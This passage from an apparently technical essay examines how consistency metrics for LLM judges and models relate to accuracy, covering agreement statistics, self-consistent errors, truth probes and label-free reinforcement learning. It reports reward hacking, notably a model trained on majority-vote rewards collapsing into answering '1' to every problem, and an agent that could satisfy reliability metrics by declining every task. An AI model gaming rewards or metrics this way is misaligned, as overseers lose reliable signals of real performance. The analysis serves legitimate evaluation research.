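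The score is misleading when used without accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum consistency and predictability before it deploys an agent. An agent that declines every task and reports zero confidence in success would meet both requirements. Its outcome consistency is 1, and so is its predictability, which depends on the squared gap between stated confidence and actual success. Its robustness to rewording, the ratio of its accuracy after rewording to its accuracy before, is 0/0. Rabanser and colleagues do warn that people could game the metrics, and they present reliability as a complement to accuracy.

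Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, give a different formula for outcome consistency, which they credit to Rabanser and colleagues. Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for finding a calculation mistake in an earlier version of their paper. The formula divides the sample variance by *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) plus a tiny constant, although the accompanying description says to divide by 0.25. The variance therefore cancels out, and with five runs, every task with mixed results scores about −0.25, whether the agent succeeded once or four times, while an agent that always fails still scores 1.

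### When the items really are equal

Sometimes a constant answer is correct. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two people rated models that analyse maps and satellite images. On one attribute they agreed on all 14 models, because nearly all the scores were the same. The study reports a kappa of 0.00 for this attribute and argues that AC1 reflects the agreement correctly. But with perfect agreement, kappa is 1 if the raters used more than one score and 0/0 if they used only one, so the 0.00 is presumably a substitute for an undefined value.

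Safety tests often have the same pattern. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) notes that in some settings the answer to whether a model refused is almost always "no". It therefore reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa, so that readers can tell real disagreement from an effect of lopsided labels. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out because its test sets are deliberately lopsided.

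Dividing by the variance is unfair to a good judge when the items are equally good. A judge that gives 100 equally good essays nearly the same mark is right, but its tiny variance makes any small shift look enormous. Oesterheld's method assumes that the critiques in his dataset differ in quality; he writes that they "presumably mostly aren't equally good". This is reasonable for a collection with a wide range of quality, but repeated runs can't check it because it is an assumption about the items.

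*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measures the two properties separately. The first measure is how much a judge's estimates of quality vary when the prompt changes. The second is the share of variance in those estimates that reflects differences between items rather than uncertainty. A low share means the judge isn't separating the items, but someone still has to decide whether it should have.

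### Pairs that should get different answers

The most direct remedy is to add control pairs, items that should get different answers. A judge that always gives the same answer fails on every control pair. Elazar and colleagues did this when they asked people to check their paraphrases. Each set of sentences contained five supposed paraphrases and two sentences that meant something else, so they could detect an annotator who accepted everything.

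We can score a judge this way by subtracting its rate of matching answers on control pairs from its rate on pairs that should match. Any judge that ignores the item, whether it always gives the same answer or tosses a coin, scores 0 on average because its answers match equally often on both kinds of pair.

The four texts in the invented example all differ in merit, so any two form a control pair. The table uses all the marks from both runs.

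| Judge | Matches, same text | Matches, different texts | Difference | Correlation with merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 8% | 42 points | 0.98 |
| Noisy | 0% | 13% | −13 points | −0.37 |
| Constant | 100% | 100% | 0 points | undefined |
| Extreme | 100% | 33% | 67 points | −0.32 |

The constant judge no longer does well, but the extreme judge does better than the careful one. The extreme judge gives different marks to the two texts in most of the control pairs, though often in the wrong order. A stricter test also requires the better text to get the higher mark. The extreme judge passes this test on only one of the six pairs, while the careful judge passes on all six in its first run. Running this test requires knowing which text in each pair is better, which is already part of an answer key.

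Swapping the order of two responses tests a judge's consistency without anyone having to know which response is better. A judge that prefers the response in position A should prefer the one in position B after the swap. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) bases a consistency score on this rule, so a judge that always chooses A fails every time. But the scoring also allows ties, which should remain ties after the swap, so a judge that always declares a tie passes every time. It also passes the paper's other test, which checks whether the judge's preferences among several responses fit a single ranking, because that ranking can have every response tied.

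Reversing the question works similarly. A colleague of Oesterheld's reports asking models "Which of A or B is more Y?" and "Which of A or B is less Y?" for some quality Y, and finding surprisingly low consistency between the answers. A model that always chose A would fail this test on every pair, but would look perfectly consistent if the question were only paraphrased.

Even with an answer key, a benchmark can't distinguish a judge that always gives the same answer from a perfect one if the correct answer is always in the same position. In an earlier version of JudgeSense, the correct response came first in every comparison, so a judge that always answered "A" scored perfectly. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark with each comparison in both orders. RewardBench, another collection of paired responses, also originally had all its correct answers in position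 A. When the correct answer is always A, observed and chance agreement with the key both equal the share of items on which the judge answers A, so kappa is 0 for any judge that ever answers B and undefined for one that never does. Norman and colleagues randomized the correct answer's position for each item, and the judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

A judge can still score well on control pairs by relying on a superficial cue such as length. In the human preference votes that JudgeSense uses, people chose the longer response in about 70% of usable comparisons. A judge that always picked the longer response would give the same verdict in every run and under every wording of the instructions. It would also reverse its choice correctly whenever the order changed, and agree with people about 70% of the time.

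## Whether consistent answers are more often correct

When a model gives conflicting answers to two versions of a question that share one correct answer, at least one of them must be wrong. If this happens on a share *d* of questions, the model's average error rate *e* over the two versions satisfies

$$e\ge\frac{d}{2}$$

A model whose answers conflict on 30% of questions therefore gets at least 15% of its answers wrong. If its answers never conflict, *d* is 0 and the bound doesn't limit its error rate.

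Repeated runs give a tighter bound. At most one distinct answer can be right, so the error rate is at least the flip rate. The five runs that ended in 25, 40, 25, 25 and 15 include at least two wrong answers. Similarly, if two texts deserve the same mark and a judge's average marks for them differ by one point, at least one average is off by half a point or more.

Inconsistent answers guarantee a minimum error rate, but the real rate can be far higher. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases. On average, models gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. At least one of the six answers must be wrong each time, which guarantees an error rate of only 2.5% to 5%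 across all six wordings. The models got about 41% of the original questions wrong.

The bound also limits inconsistency, since *d* can't exceed 2*e*, so a model's accuracy sets a minimum level of agreement. We should therefore expect arithmetic alone to produce some correlation between accuracy and consistency among strong models.

### Comparing models

Lunardi and colleagues found opposite trends for small and large models. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the correlation between accuracy and consistency was −0.51, so the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. Among larger models, it was +0.79. They suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they barely understand the question, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the most consistent of these models are also the most often wrong.

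In their accuracy table, four of the weakest models, from three different developers, have identical scores on all six benchmarks: 22%, 25%, 23%, 27%, 22% and 25%. Two more differ from these by one percentage point on a single benchmark. Models guessing at random among four options would score close to 25% on every benchmark, and be very unlikely to score as low as 22% on the first, which has 2,566 questions. The six models probably chose the same option number almost every time, like the constant judge. This would give them nearly perfect consistency and about 25% accuracy, so they alone could account for much of the negative correlation.

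The positive correlation is also less informative than it looks. The large models averaged between 72% and 87% accuracy, and in that range the bound already limits how inconsistent they can be. Each point in the analysis is one model on one benchmark. Models answer easy benchmarks both correctly and consistently, so the correlation could be positive even if all the large models were equally accurate and equally consistent.

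In one side experiment, the models reasoned step by step and the majority answer from five runs was used. Accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, while consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7%.

Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025) conclude in *RCScore* that consistency is a valuable proxy for accuracy. They gave ten open models problems from four mathematics and science benchmarks, with the instruction phrased as a statement, a question, a command and an exclamation ("How important it is to solve the problem step by step!"). They measured how similar a model's four responses were in grammar, vocabulary and organisation. Across the 40 pairs of model and benchmark, this similarity correlated with accuracy at 0.73 when the models always chose the most likely token, and at 0.66 with a method that included sampling.

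The similarity score compares the style of the responses, not the final answers, so two solutions that follow the same steps can score as similar even if they end in different numbers. Much of the correlation could also come from differences between the benchmarks, which vary greatly in difficulty. Without sampling, the average similarity was about 0.60 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.46 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which most of the models scored below 10%. Within a single benchmark, the pattern can reverse. On GSM8K, similarity fell from 0.59 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.52 for the largest, although larger models in a family are usually more accurate.

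Oesterheld used one task for all models, which avoids this problem. He compared the inconsistency of 32 judges on his 398 reworded critiques with their error in ranking critiques by quality, measured against expert ratings. The Pearson correlation was 0.38 (*p* = 0.03), so judges that ranked more accurately tended to be more consistent. This figure excludes one small Qwen model, which was about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst judge. Including it lowers the Pearson correlation to 0.19 (*p* = 0.30) but hardly changes the rank correlation, from 0.36 to 0.35, because rank correlation uses only the order of the values and is less affected by one extreme value.

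Even a correlation of 0.38 means consistency accounts for only about 14% of the variance in ranking error. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent judges. The five older judges described earlier showed a mismatch between consistency and MT-Bench scores, which fits this weak relationship.

### General ability as a common cause

Accuracy and consistency may be correlated across models only because more capable models are better at both. Oesterheld notes that scores on his ranking task closely follow general ability. One of his colleagues reports that consistency also rises with ability, and expects this to confound many of the results.

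Even a moderate link between general ability and consistency would be enough to explain the correlation of 0.38 that Oesterheld found between ranking error and inconsistency. Suppose, using invented figures, that ability has a correlation of −0.85 with ranking error and −0.45 with inconsistency. Ability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.45 ≈ 0.38 between ranking error and inconsistency.

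In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found that more consistent models made more mistakes, after controlling for benchmark performance. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on whether each model's judgment of its own output matched the instruction it had been given to produce it. For example, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. It is consistent if it chooses "none of the above". In a set of clinical cases, the models that did better on such tests also reproduced more errors that physicians had confirmed.

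This kind of consistency differs from agreement between repeated answers, and it could plausibly accompany errors because a model that misunderstands a concept in the same way when it writes and when it checks will approve its own mistakes. Some of the tests also require the model to judge whether an output meets a criterion, so a model that tends to say yes could do well on them. The correction for chance assumes that guessing is right half the time on yes-or-no tests, so it wouldn't remove the effect of that tendency. The result is a reason not to choose the most self-consistent model by default, but ten models are too few to show that consistency causes mistakes.

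### Comparing prompts for one model

In his second experiment, Oesterheld tested only GPT-5 Nano. He gave it 116 prompts randomly assembled from expert-written instructions and example ratings, and measured inconsistency and ranking error under each. Differences in general ability between models can't affect this comparison. He considers it the more important one because someone who wants a better judge can easily change the prompt.

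The Pearson correlation was 0.24 (*p* = 0.0095) and the rank correlation was 0.28. The same experiment with Claude Haiku 3 gave 0.03 and 0.13 over 105 prompts, neither distinguishable from zero. Anthropic retired Haiku 3 before he could gather more data.

These results don't show that the two models behave differently. With about a hundred prompts each, the gap between 0.24 and 0.03 is only about one and a half times its standard error. Combining the two values gives roughly 0.14, which is weak but probably above zero.

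Suppose we have no answer key and pick the most consistent of 116 prompts. If consistency and ranking error are both roughly normally distributed, that prompt will be about 2.6 standard deviations better than average in consistency. With a correlation of 0.24, it will be only 0.24 × 2.6 = 0.6 standard deviations better than average in ranking error. Picking a prompt this way helps, but much less than picking one with an answer key would.

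Noise in both measures weakens the observed correlation, so the true correlation could be higher. Oesterheld reports that nearly all the prompts' confidence intervals overlapped, and he leaves open whether more samples and questions would give a stronger signal. He also varied the temperature at random along with the prompt, which he now regards as arguably a mistake, but temperature had no significant relationship with either measure.

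The correlation may have another explanation, because he divides inconsistency by the variance of the ratings. A prompt that stops a judge from telling good critiques from bad ones makes the ranking worse and also lowers that variance, which raises the normalised inconsistency. Some of the correlation may therefore come from how well the judge separates critiques rather than from how stable its ratings are. Correlating ranking error separately with the shift under rewording and with the variance would show which matters.

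### Stable ratings that people disagree with

In the September 2026 study *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small judge models from 2024 scored each of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
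| Average absolute error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score minus average human score | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

The judges' scores hardly varied between runs, so random variation can't explain the low correlations, and averaging more runs would not have helped much. Their errors were systematic, and Llama overrated the answers by 23 points on average.

Llama's correlation with people was also much higher for factual questions (0.59) than for mathematics (0.03), so its high overall consistency did not show where its scores were useful. The two judges correlated with each other at 0.53, more than either did with people, which suggests that they shared some mistakes.

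The study is narrow because it used only 100 questions and took all the answers from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If most of the answers were poor, the small differences in quality would also have lowered the correlations. The paper doesn't report the judges' temperature. At a temperature near zero, we would expect almost any judge to give identical scores, so the 97.3% figure may reflect the settings more than Llama itself.

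The nine human raters gave surprisingly uniform scores. The correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.967 and was never below 0.939. Human raters on MT-Bench agreed much less, though the comparison is loose because they chose between two chatbots. Still, nine people who independently score open-ended answers from 0 to 100 would normally differ more. The answers they scored may have been obviously good or bad, or the nine raters may have shared detailed rules. If something other than quality drove their agreement, the judges' low correlations would be harder to interpret.

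### Errors that repeat

Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that a model's consistent answers were right more often than its inconsistent ones, at least on school mathematics. However, a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the term "self-consistent errors" for wrong answers that a model repeats when asked again. For each question, they generated one answer without sampling, then sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If the first answer was wrong, it counted as a self-consistent error when all 16 answers had the same meaning according to an entailment model, and as an inconsistent error otherwise. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models from 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly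 more.

An invented example shows what this implies. A small and a large model each answer 1,000 questions several times.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer, right | 300 | 700 |
| Always the same answer, wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Answer varies, usual answer right | 300 | 100 |
| Answer varies, usual answer wrong | 300 | 100 |

A stable answer from the large model is more trustworthy, since 100 of its 800 stable answers are wrong, compared with 100 of the small model's 400. But half of the large model's errors are stable, compared with a quarter of the small model's. As models improve, stability can become a better sign that an answer is right, while the remaining errors become harder to find by asking again.

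Tan and colleagues also tested methods for detecting errors. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for semantic entropy, which treats variation in meaning as a sign of error.

| Model | Science, inconsistent errors | Science, self-consistent errors | Trivia, inconsistent errors | Trivia, self-consistent errors |
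|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The method's failure on self-consistent errors follows almost entirely from their definition. If every sample has the same meaning, the entropy is zero, the lowest possible value, so the method can't rank a self-consistent error as more suspicious than a right answer. The test on inconsistent errors favours the method, because it excludes the errors the method can't detect. In ordinary use, performance would lie somewhere between these two results.

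A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, which repeated sampling from the first model can't reveal. On questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on a second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answer. Combining this classifier with a similar one for the first model raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

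However, some errors occur in many models. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 questions meant to be easy for people, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. On three of the questions, no model answered correctly in any run. If all eight gave the same wrong answer, comparing their answers would not have exposed the error.

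### Stable answers and stated reasons

A right answer can also come with reasons that played no part in producing it. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, studied this in six models on 150 questions from the US medical licensing exam. They call an explanation faithful if the clinical concepts it cites affect the answer. They removed the cited concepts from the question one at a time and asked the model again each time. The faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer.

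One question described a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o mini cited five concepts in support of its answer. Its answer changed when the experimenters removed three of them, including the heart defect, but not when they removed the facial features or the mother's substance use, so the score was 3/5, or 0.60. The average over all models and questions was 0.233.

Bolla and colleagues also asked each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and recorded how often the answers agreed. Agreement had a rank correlation of −0.47 with the faithfulness score, so explanations of stable answers seemed less faithful. They conclude that a model may repeat an answer because it relies on a stable shortcut.

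A more mundane explanation for the correlation is that an unstable answer often changes even when nothing has been removed from the question. If a model splits its answers 60 to 40 between two options, two runs of the unchanged question differ 48% of the time, so every cited concept will seem to matter about half the time. With a 95 to 5 split, the runs differ 9.5% of the time. Chance alone would therefore give unstable answers higher faithfulness scores, and Bolla and colleagues describe no correction for it. They could correct for it by asking the unchanged question again and subtracting the rate at which the answer changes, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did for judges.

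The same problem affects their finding that explanations were more faithful for wrong answers than for right ones (0.398 against 0.212), since wrong answers also tend to be less stable. Redundant clues could add to the effect. If an easy question contains three signs of the same disease, removing one shouldn't change a good doctor's answer either.

Apart from these problems, the −0.47 concerns the explanations, not whether the answers were right. The study does support a link between accuracy and agreement across runs. The least accurate model, OpenBioLLM, was right 55% of the time and had an average agreement of 0.73, while the most accurate, MedGemma, was right 87% of the time and had an average agreement of 0.96. Across the six models, accuracy and agreement have a correlation of 0.98, although general ability could again explain this.

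### Comparing answers to the same question

In most of the comparisons so far, the model's ability or the question's difficulty could explain the link between consistency and correctness. Comparing a model's right and wrong answers to the same question holds both constant. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for five open reasoning models in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*. They used only problems on which the model had given at least one right and one wrong answer. They cut off each chain of reasoning after three quarters of its length, had the model complete it again, and checked whether it reached the same answer.

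| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B, right answers reproduced | GPT-OSS-120B, wrong answers reproduced | Nemotron 2 9B, right answers reproduced | Nemotron 2 9B, wrong answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| HMMT February 2026 | 87.8% | 48.1% | 79.3% | 49.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% | 69.5% | 43.2% |
| Brumo 2025 | 83.8% | 56.7% | 81.2% | 54.7% |

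The first benchmark covers science and the other three are mathematics competitions. Right answers recurred more often than wrong ones for all five models on all four benchmarks. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that stability and correctness are linked, because the right and wrong answers came from the same model on the same problems.

But a reproduced answer can still easily be wrong. If half of GPT-OSS-120B's first answers to an AIME problem are right, the rates in the table imply that a reproduced answer is right with probability 0.955/(0.955 + 0.617) = 0.61, only slightly above the original 0.5. An answer that isn't reproduced is right with probability 0.045/(0.045 + 0.383) = 0.11. As with the bound of *d*/2, disagreement is better evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. One likely reason wrong answers are reproduced so often is that the second attempt reuses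 three quarters of the original reasoning, including any early mistake.

Iwase and colleagues used the difference to improve majority voting over samples. In their method, an answer that reappears gets more weight than one that appears only once. With two possible answers, the attempts that change their answer give each side the same weight and cancel out. If a share π of first answers is right, and right and wrong answers are reproduced at rates *r_C* and *r_W*, the right answer wins over many attempts when π*r_C* is greater than (1 − π)*r_W*, which means

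$$\pi>\frac{r_W}{r_C+r_W}$$

An ordinary vote needs π above one half. With GPT-OSS-120B's rates on the science benchmark, the weighted vote needs π above only 0.223/(0.660 + 0.223) = 0.25. Real problems have more than two possible answers and the rates vary between problems, so 0.25 is only illustrative. In the experiments, the weighted vote reached the best accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

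Iwase and colleagues also explain why results pooled over many problems can mislead. A score that is high on easy problems and low on hard ones will seem to predict correctness well, even if it is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones on any single problem. Such a score is enough for deciding which questions to send to a human expert, but it doesn't help in choosing between competing answers to one question. Their own design is also limited, because it excludes problems that the model always gets wrong and therefore omits the self-consistent errors, for which stability is the worst guide to correctness.

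### Counting only answers that are stable and correct

Some measures count a task only if every attempt succeeds. The best known is passᵏ, which the customer-service benchmark τ-bench introduced. It estimates the probability that *k* attempts at a task all succeed, while the older pass@k estimates the probability that at least one does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the estimators for *n* attempts with *c* successes:

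$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The second fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. With four successes in five attempts and *k* = 3, four of the ten possible groups contain only successes, so passᵏ is 0.4 and pass@k is 1. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 0.51, but this method overestimates passᵏ on average. The estimators assume that attempts don't affect each other, so an agent that edits files needs a fresh copy of them for each attempt.

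These measures can change which model looks better. The table gives some of Tang's results for questions like the one about the rental car.

| Model | Average accuracy | Right in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.7% | 24.0% |

Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 had more questions that it got right on every attempt. Tang calls this measure, shown in the last column, "consistency", although a model that always gives the same wrong answer would score zero on it. Tang reports that each model answered every question ten times, but also that each gave 300 responses to the 100 questions, which is three per question. Three is more likely, because the accuracies all fit whole numbers of right answers out of 300, so the last column can't be compared with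 rates from ten runs.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the same idea to compare settings for one agent. It marks each task as consistently solved or not under each setting, then applies McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose status changed. If 12 tasks become consistently solved under a new setting and 4 others no longer are, the test measures how easily a 12-to-4 split could arise by chance.

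*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a medical benchmark, also reports agreement between runs, measured as the share of cases that get the same verdict every time. It splits this share into cases where the verdict is always right (passᵏ) and cases that always get the same wrong verdict. Two invented models show why this split is useful.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in every run | 90% | 80% |
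| Always right | 60% | 78% |
| Always the same wrong verdict | 30% | 2% |

Model A is more self-consistent, but a third of its stable verdicts are wrong. Model B's stable verdicts are nearly always right, so a hospital could accept those and have a doctor review the unstable 20%.

All these measures need an answer key, so they lack the main advantage of consistency measures. Without a key, they can't score a model's judgments of philosophical arguments when experts disagree about which arguments are good. A passᵏ of 60% alone also doesn't show whether the model is always or only sometimes wrong on the other 40%, and these two problems need different fixes.

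A small answer key can be enough to estimate how often stable answers are wrong. Someone with 10,000 unlabelled questions could run the model several times on each, pick 200 of the stable answers at random and have an expert check them. If 20 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. The estimate would hold only for that model, that prompt and questions of the same kind.

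## What happens when models are trained to be consistent

Developers can't teach a model to reason better about some questions simply by rewarding right answers, because experts disagree on what those answers are. Oesterheld's examples are whether insects are conscious and which theory of rational decision is right. But people who disagree about the answers often agree on how the answers should relate to each other. For example, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box instead of two in a thought experiment called Newcomb's problem. Someone who rejects the theory can still accept that a model should be at least as confident in taking one box as it is in the theory.

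Checking such relations is also easy to automate, because models can write the rewordings and a program can compare the answers. Oesterheld hopes that training on consistency would make a model think philosophical issues through more carefully. His experiments only compared existing models and prompts, and the link between consistency and competence was weak. Training is a much harder test of the measure, because it can reinforce any behaviour that scores well, including ways of answering that ignore the question.

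### A statement and its negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used consistency to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and left the model itself unchanged. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the two probabilities, *p⁺* and *p⁻*, should add up to 1.

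A probe that answers 0.5 to everything meets this requirement perfectly. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that penalises the probe unless at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. Their method, contrast-consistent search, minimises the average of both terms over *n* questions:

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\left[p_i^+-(1-p_i^-)\right]^2+\min\{p_i^+,p_i^-\}^2\right)$$

| *p⁺* | *p⁻* | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
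|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each term rules out the other's trivial solution. But a probe could still reach a loss of zero by giving 1 to every statement that ends in "Yes" and 0 to every statement that ends in "No", which is another case of the constant judge. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of the "Yes" statements from the activations of each "Yes" statement, and did the same for the "No" statements. The probe converts a weighted sum of the activations to a probability. After the subtraction, that sum has the same average in both groups, so the probe can't rate every statement in one group high and every statement in the other low.

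The probe was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models from 2022 or earlier, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 80%. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe's division means "yes", so for these figures they used the answer key to choose the labelling with the higher accuracy.

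More rules would exclude more empty solutions, but not all of them. In the earlier test with three labels, exactly one of which applies, a model can give ⅓ to each label and ⅔ to each statement like "not A" or "B or C", and so satisfy all the equations without using the item.

### Other features that fit the rule

Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model's activations other than truth would be consistent in this way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be just as consistent. If *h(q)* is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, a probe can set *p⁺* = *h(q)* and *p⁻* = 1 − *h(q)*. The two probabilities then add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

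The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. They then trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, 50 times from different random starting points. The probes were supposed to learn whether each review was positive, but their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, and many instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

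In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This result is less damaging than the one with random words, because the probes could still have been tracking whether the statement was true. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone always copies, and then continued with "I think it is" and a label. If the speaker copies Alice, "I think it is positive" is true whenever Alice thinks the review is positive.

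The consistency rule may have contributed little to the original results. Farquhar and colleagues relay an observation by Emmons that a standard method, which finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, was about 97% to 98% as effective without any consistency loss. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, which is the final word, and the method then relies on truth being the next most prominent. Truth may often be the next most prominent difference in ordinary sets of questions, but a low loss can't confirm this.

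### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. It makes responses that earned more than the average reward more likely and the others less likely. The reward usually comes from an answer key or a program that checks the answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the key with majority voting over samples. At each step, the model answered 16 mathematics problems 32 times each. With *â* as the most common final answer to a problem, the reward for a response *y* was

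$$r(y)=\mathbb{1}\left[\text{answer}(y)=\hat a\right]$$

If 20 of the 32 responses end in 12, those 20 get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The model then becomes more likely to answer 12, so 12 is more likely to be the majority answer next time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under such a reward, the probability of the initially most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

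Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer it might give. It answers 60 of them correctly 70% of the time and the other 40 correctly only 30% of the time, so its accuracy is 54%. If training makes the model always give the answer it previously gave most often to each question, accuracy rises to 60% and pairwise agreement rises from 0.58 to 1. But the model now gets the 40 harder questions wrong every time, so all its remaining errors are self-consistent.

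The early gains were large. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from 2024, on three collections of problems and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. At its best, its accuracy was about double what it had been before this training. When trained on two of the three collections, it matched a model trained with the correct answers. When trained on DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of the final performance of the model trained with correct answers.

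Some of these gains may not come from the information in the votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites several studies in which models improved because of spurious rewards or because test problems had leaked into their training data. Training a comparison model with random rewards would help separate these effects.

### The collapse into one answer

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply. At the same time, the reward jumped and the model's token probabilities moved far from their original values. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by a final answer of 1.

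Answering 1 to everything is an optimal solution, as Shafayat and colleagues point out, because the model always agrees with its own majority and earns the full reward on every problem. A model that settles on a different answer for each problem earns the same reward, so the reward does not favour solving the problems. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that hard problems make collapse more likely because giving a fixed answer is easier to learn than the mathematics.

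Training on only the 30 problems of a 2024 competition did not cause collapse. The model soon settled on one answer for each problem. All its responses to a problem then earned the same reward, so it had no differences in reward to learn from.

They tried three remedies on DAPO:

- **Stopping early.** Checking accuracy on 1% of the problems, with correct answers, was enough to find a good stopping point.
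- **Fixing the labels.** They computed the majority answers once, from the untrained model, and rewarded agreement with those. Training became much more stable, and performance was similar.
- **Using easy problems.** Training on the easiest third prevented collapse for three passes through the data, even when they chose the problems by the size of the majority and not with an answer key.

When the labels are fixed to the untrained model's usual answers, a model that answers 1 to every problem earns a reward only where the label is 1, so this constant solution is no longer optimal. But the labels still contain the untrained model's mistakes. Training on easy problems does not remove the constant solution, and Shafayat and colleagues expect that collapse could still occur with longer training.

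*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar collapse under the majority reward. In one example, the model reasoned correctly and then gave 0 as its final answer. Using rephrased questions as a further signal made training more stable and typically gave better results than majority rewards on the original questions, the rephrased ones or both together. But if the reward depends only on agreement between answers to the original and rephrased questions, a model that always answers 0 still gets the full reward. Rephrasing only makes it harder for training to reach that constant answer.

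The problem seems to be common, at least in small models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested the majority reward and a reward for the model's own certainty on several models and subjects. With prolonged training, every model failed in some way except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is specialised in mathematics, and it stayed stable only with the majority reward. The certainty reward made it collapse after about 200 steps. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), researchers still haven't settled when training without labels works.

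### Adding the correct answers

Training against an answer key keeps a model from succeeding by giving the same answer to every question. Choi fine-tuned three small models on multiple-choice questions from RoParQ. In the training instructions, Choi asked the models to restate each question, paraphrase it, and check that they would choose the same option for the paraphrase before answering.

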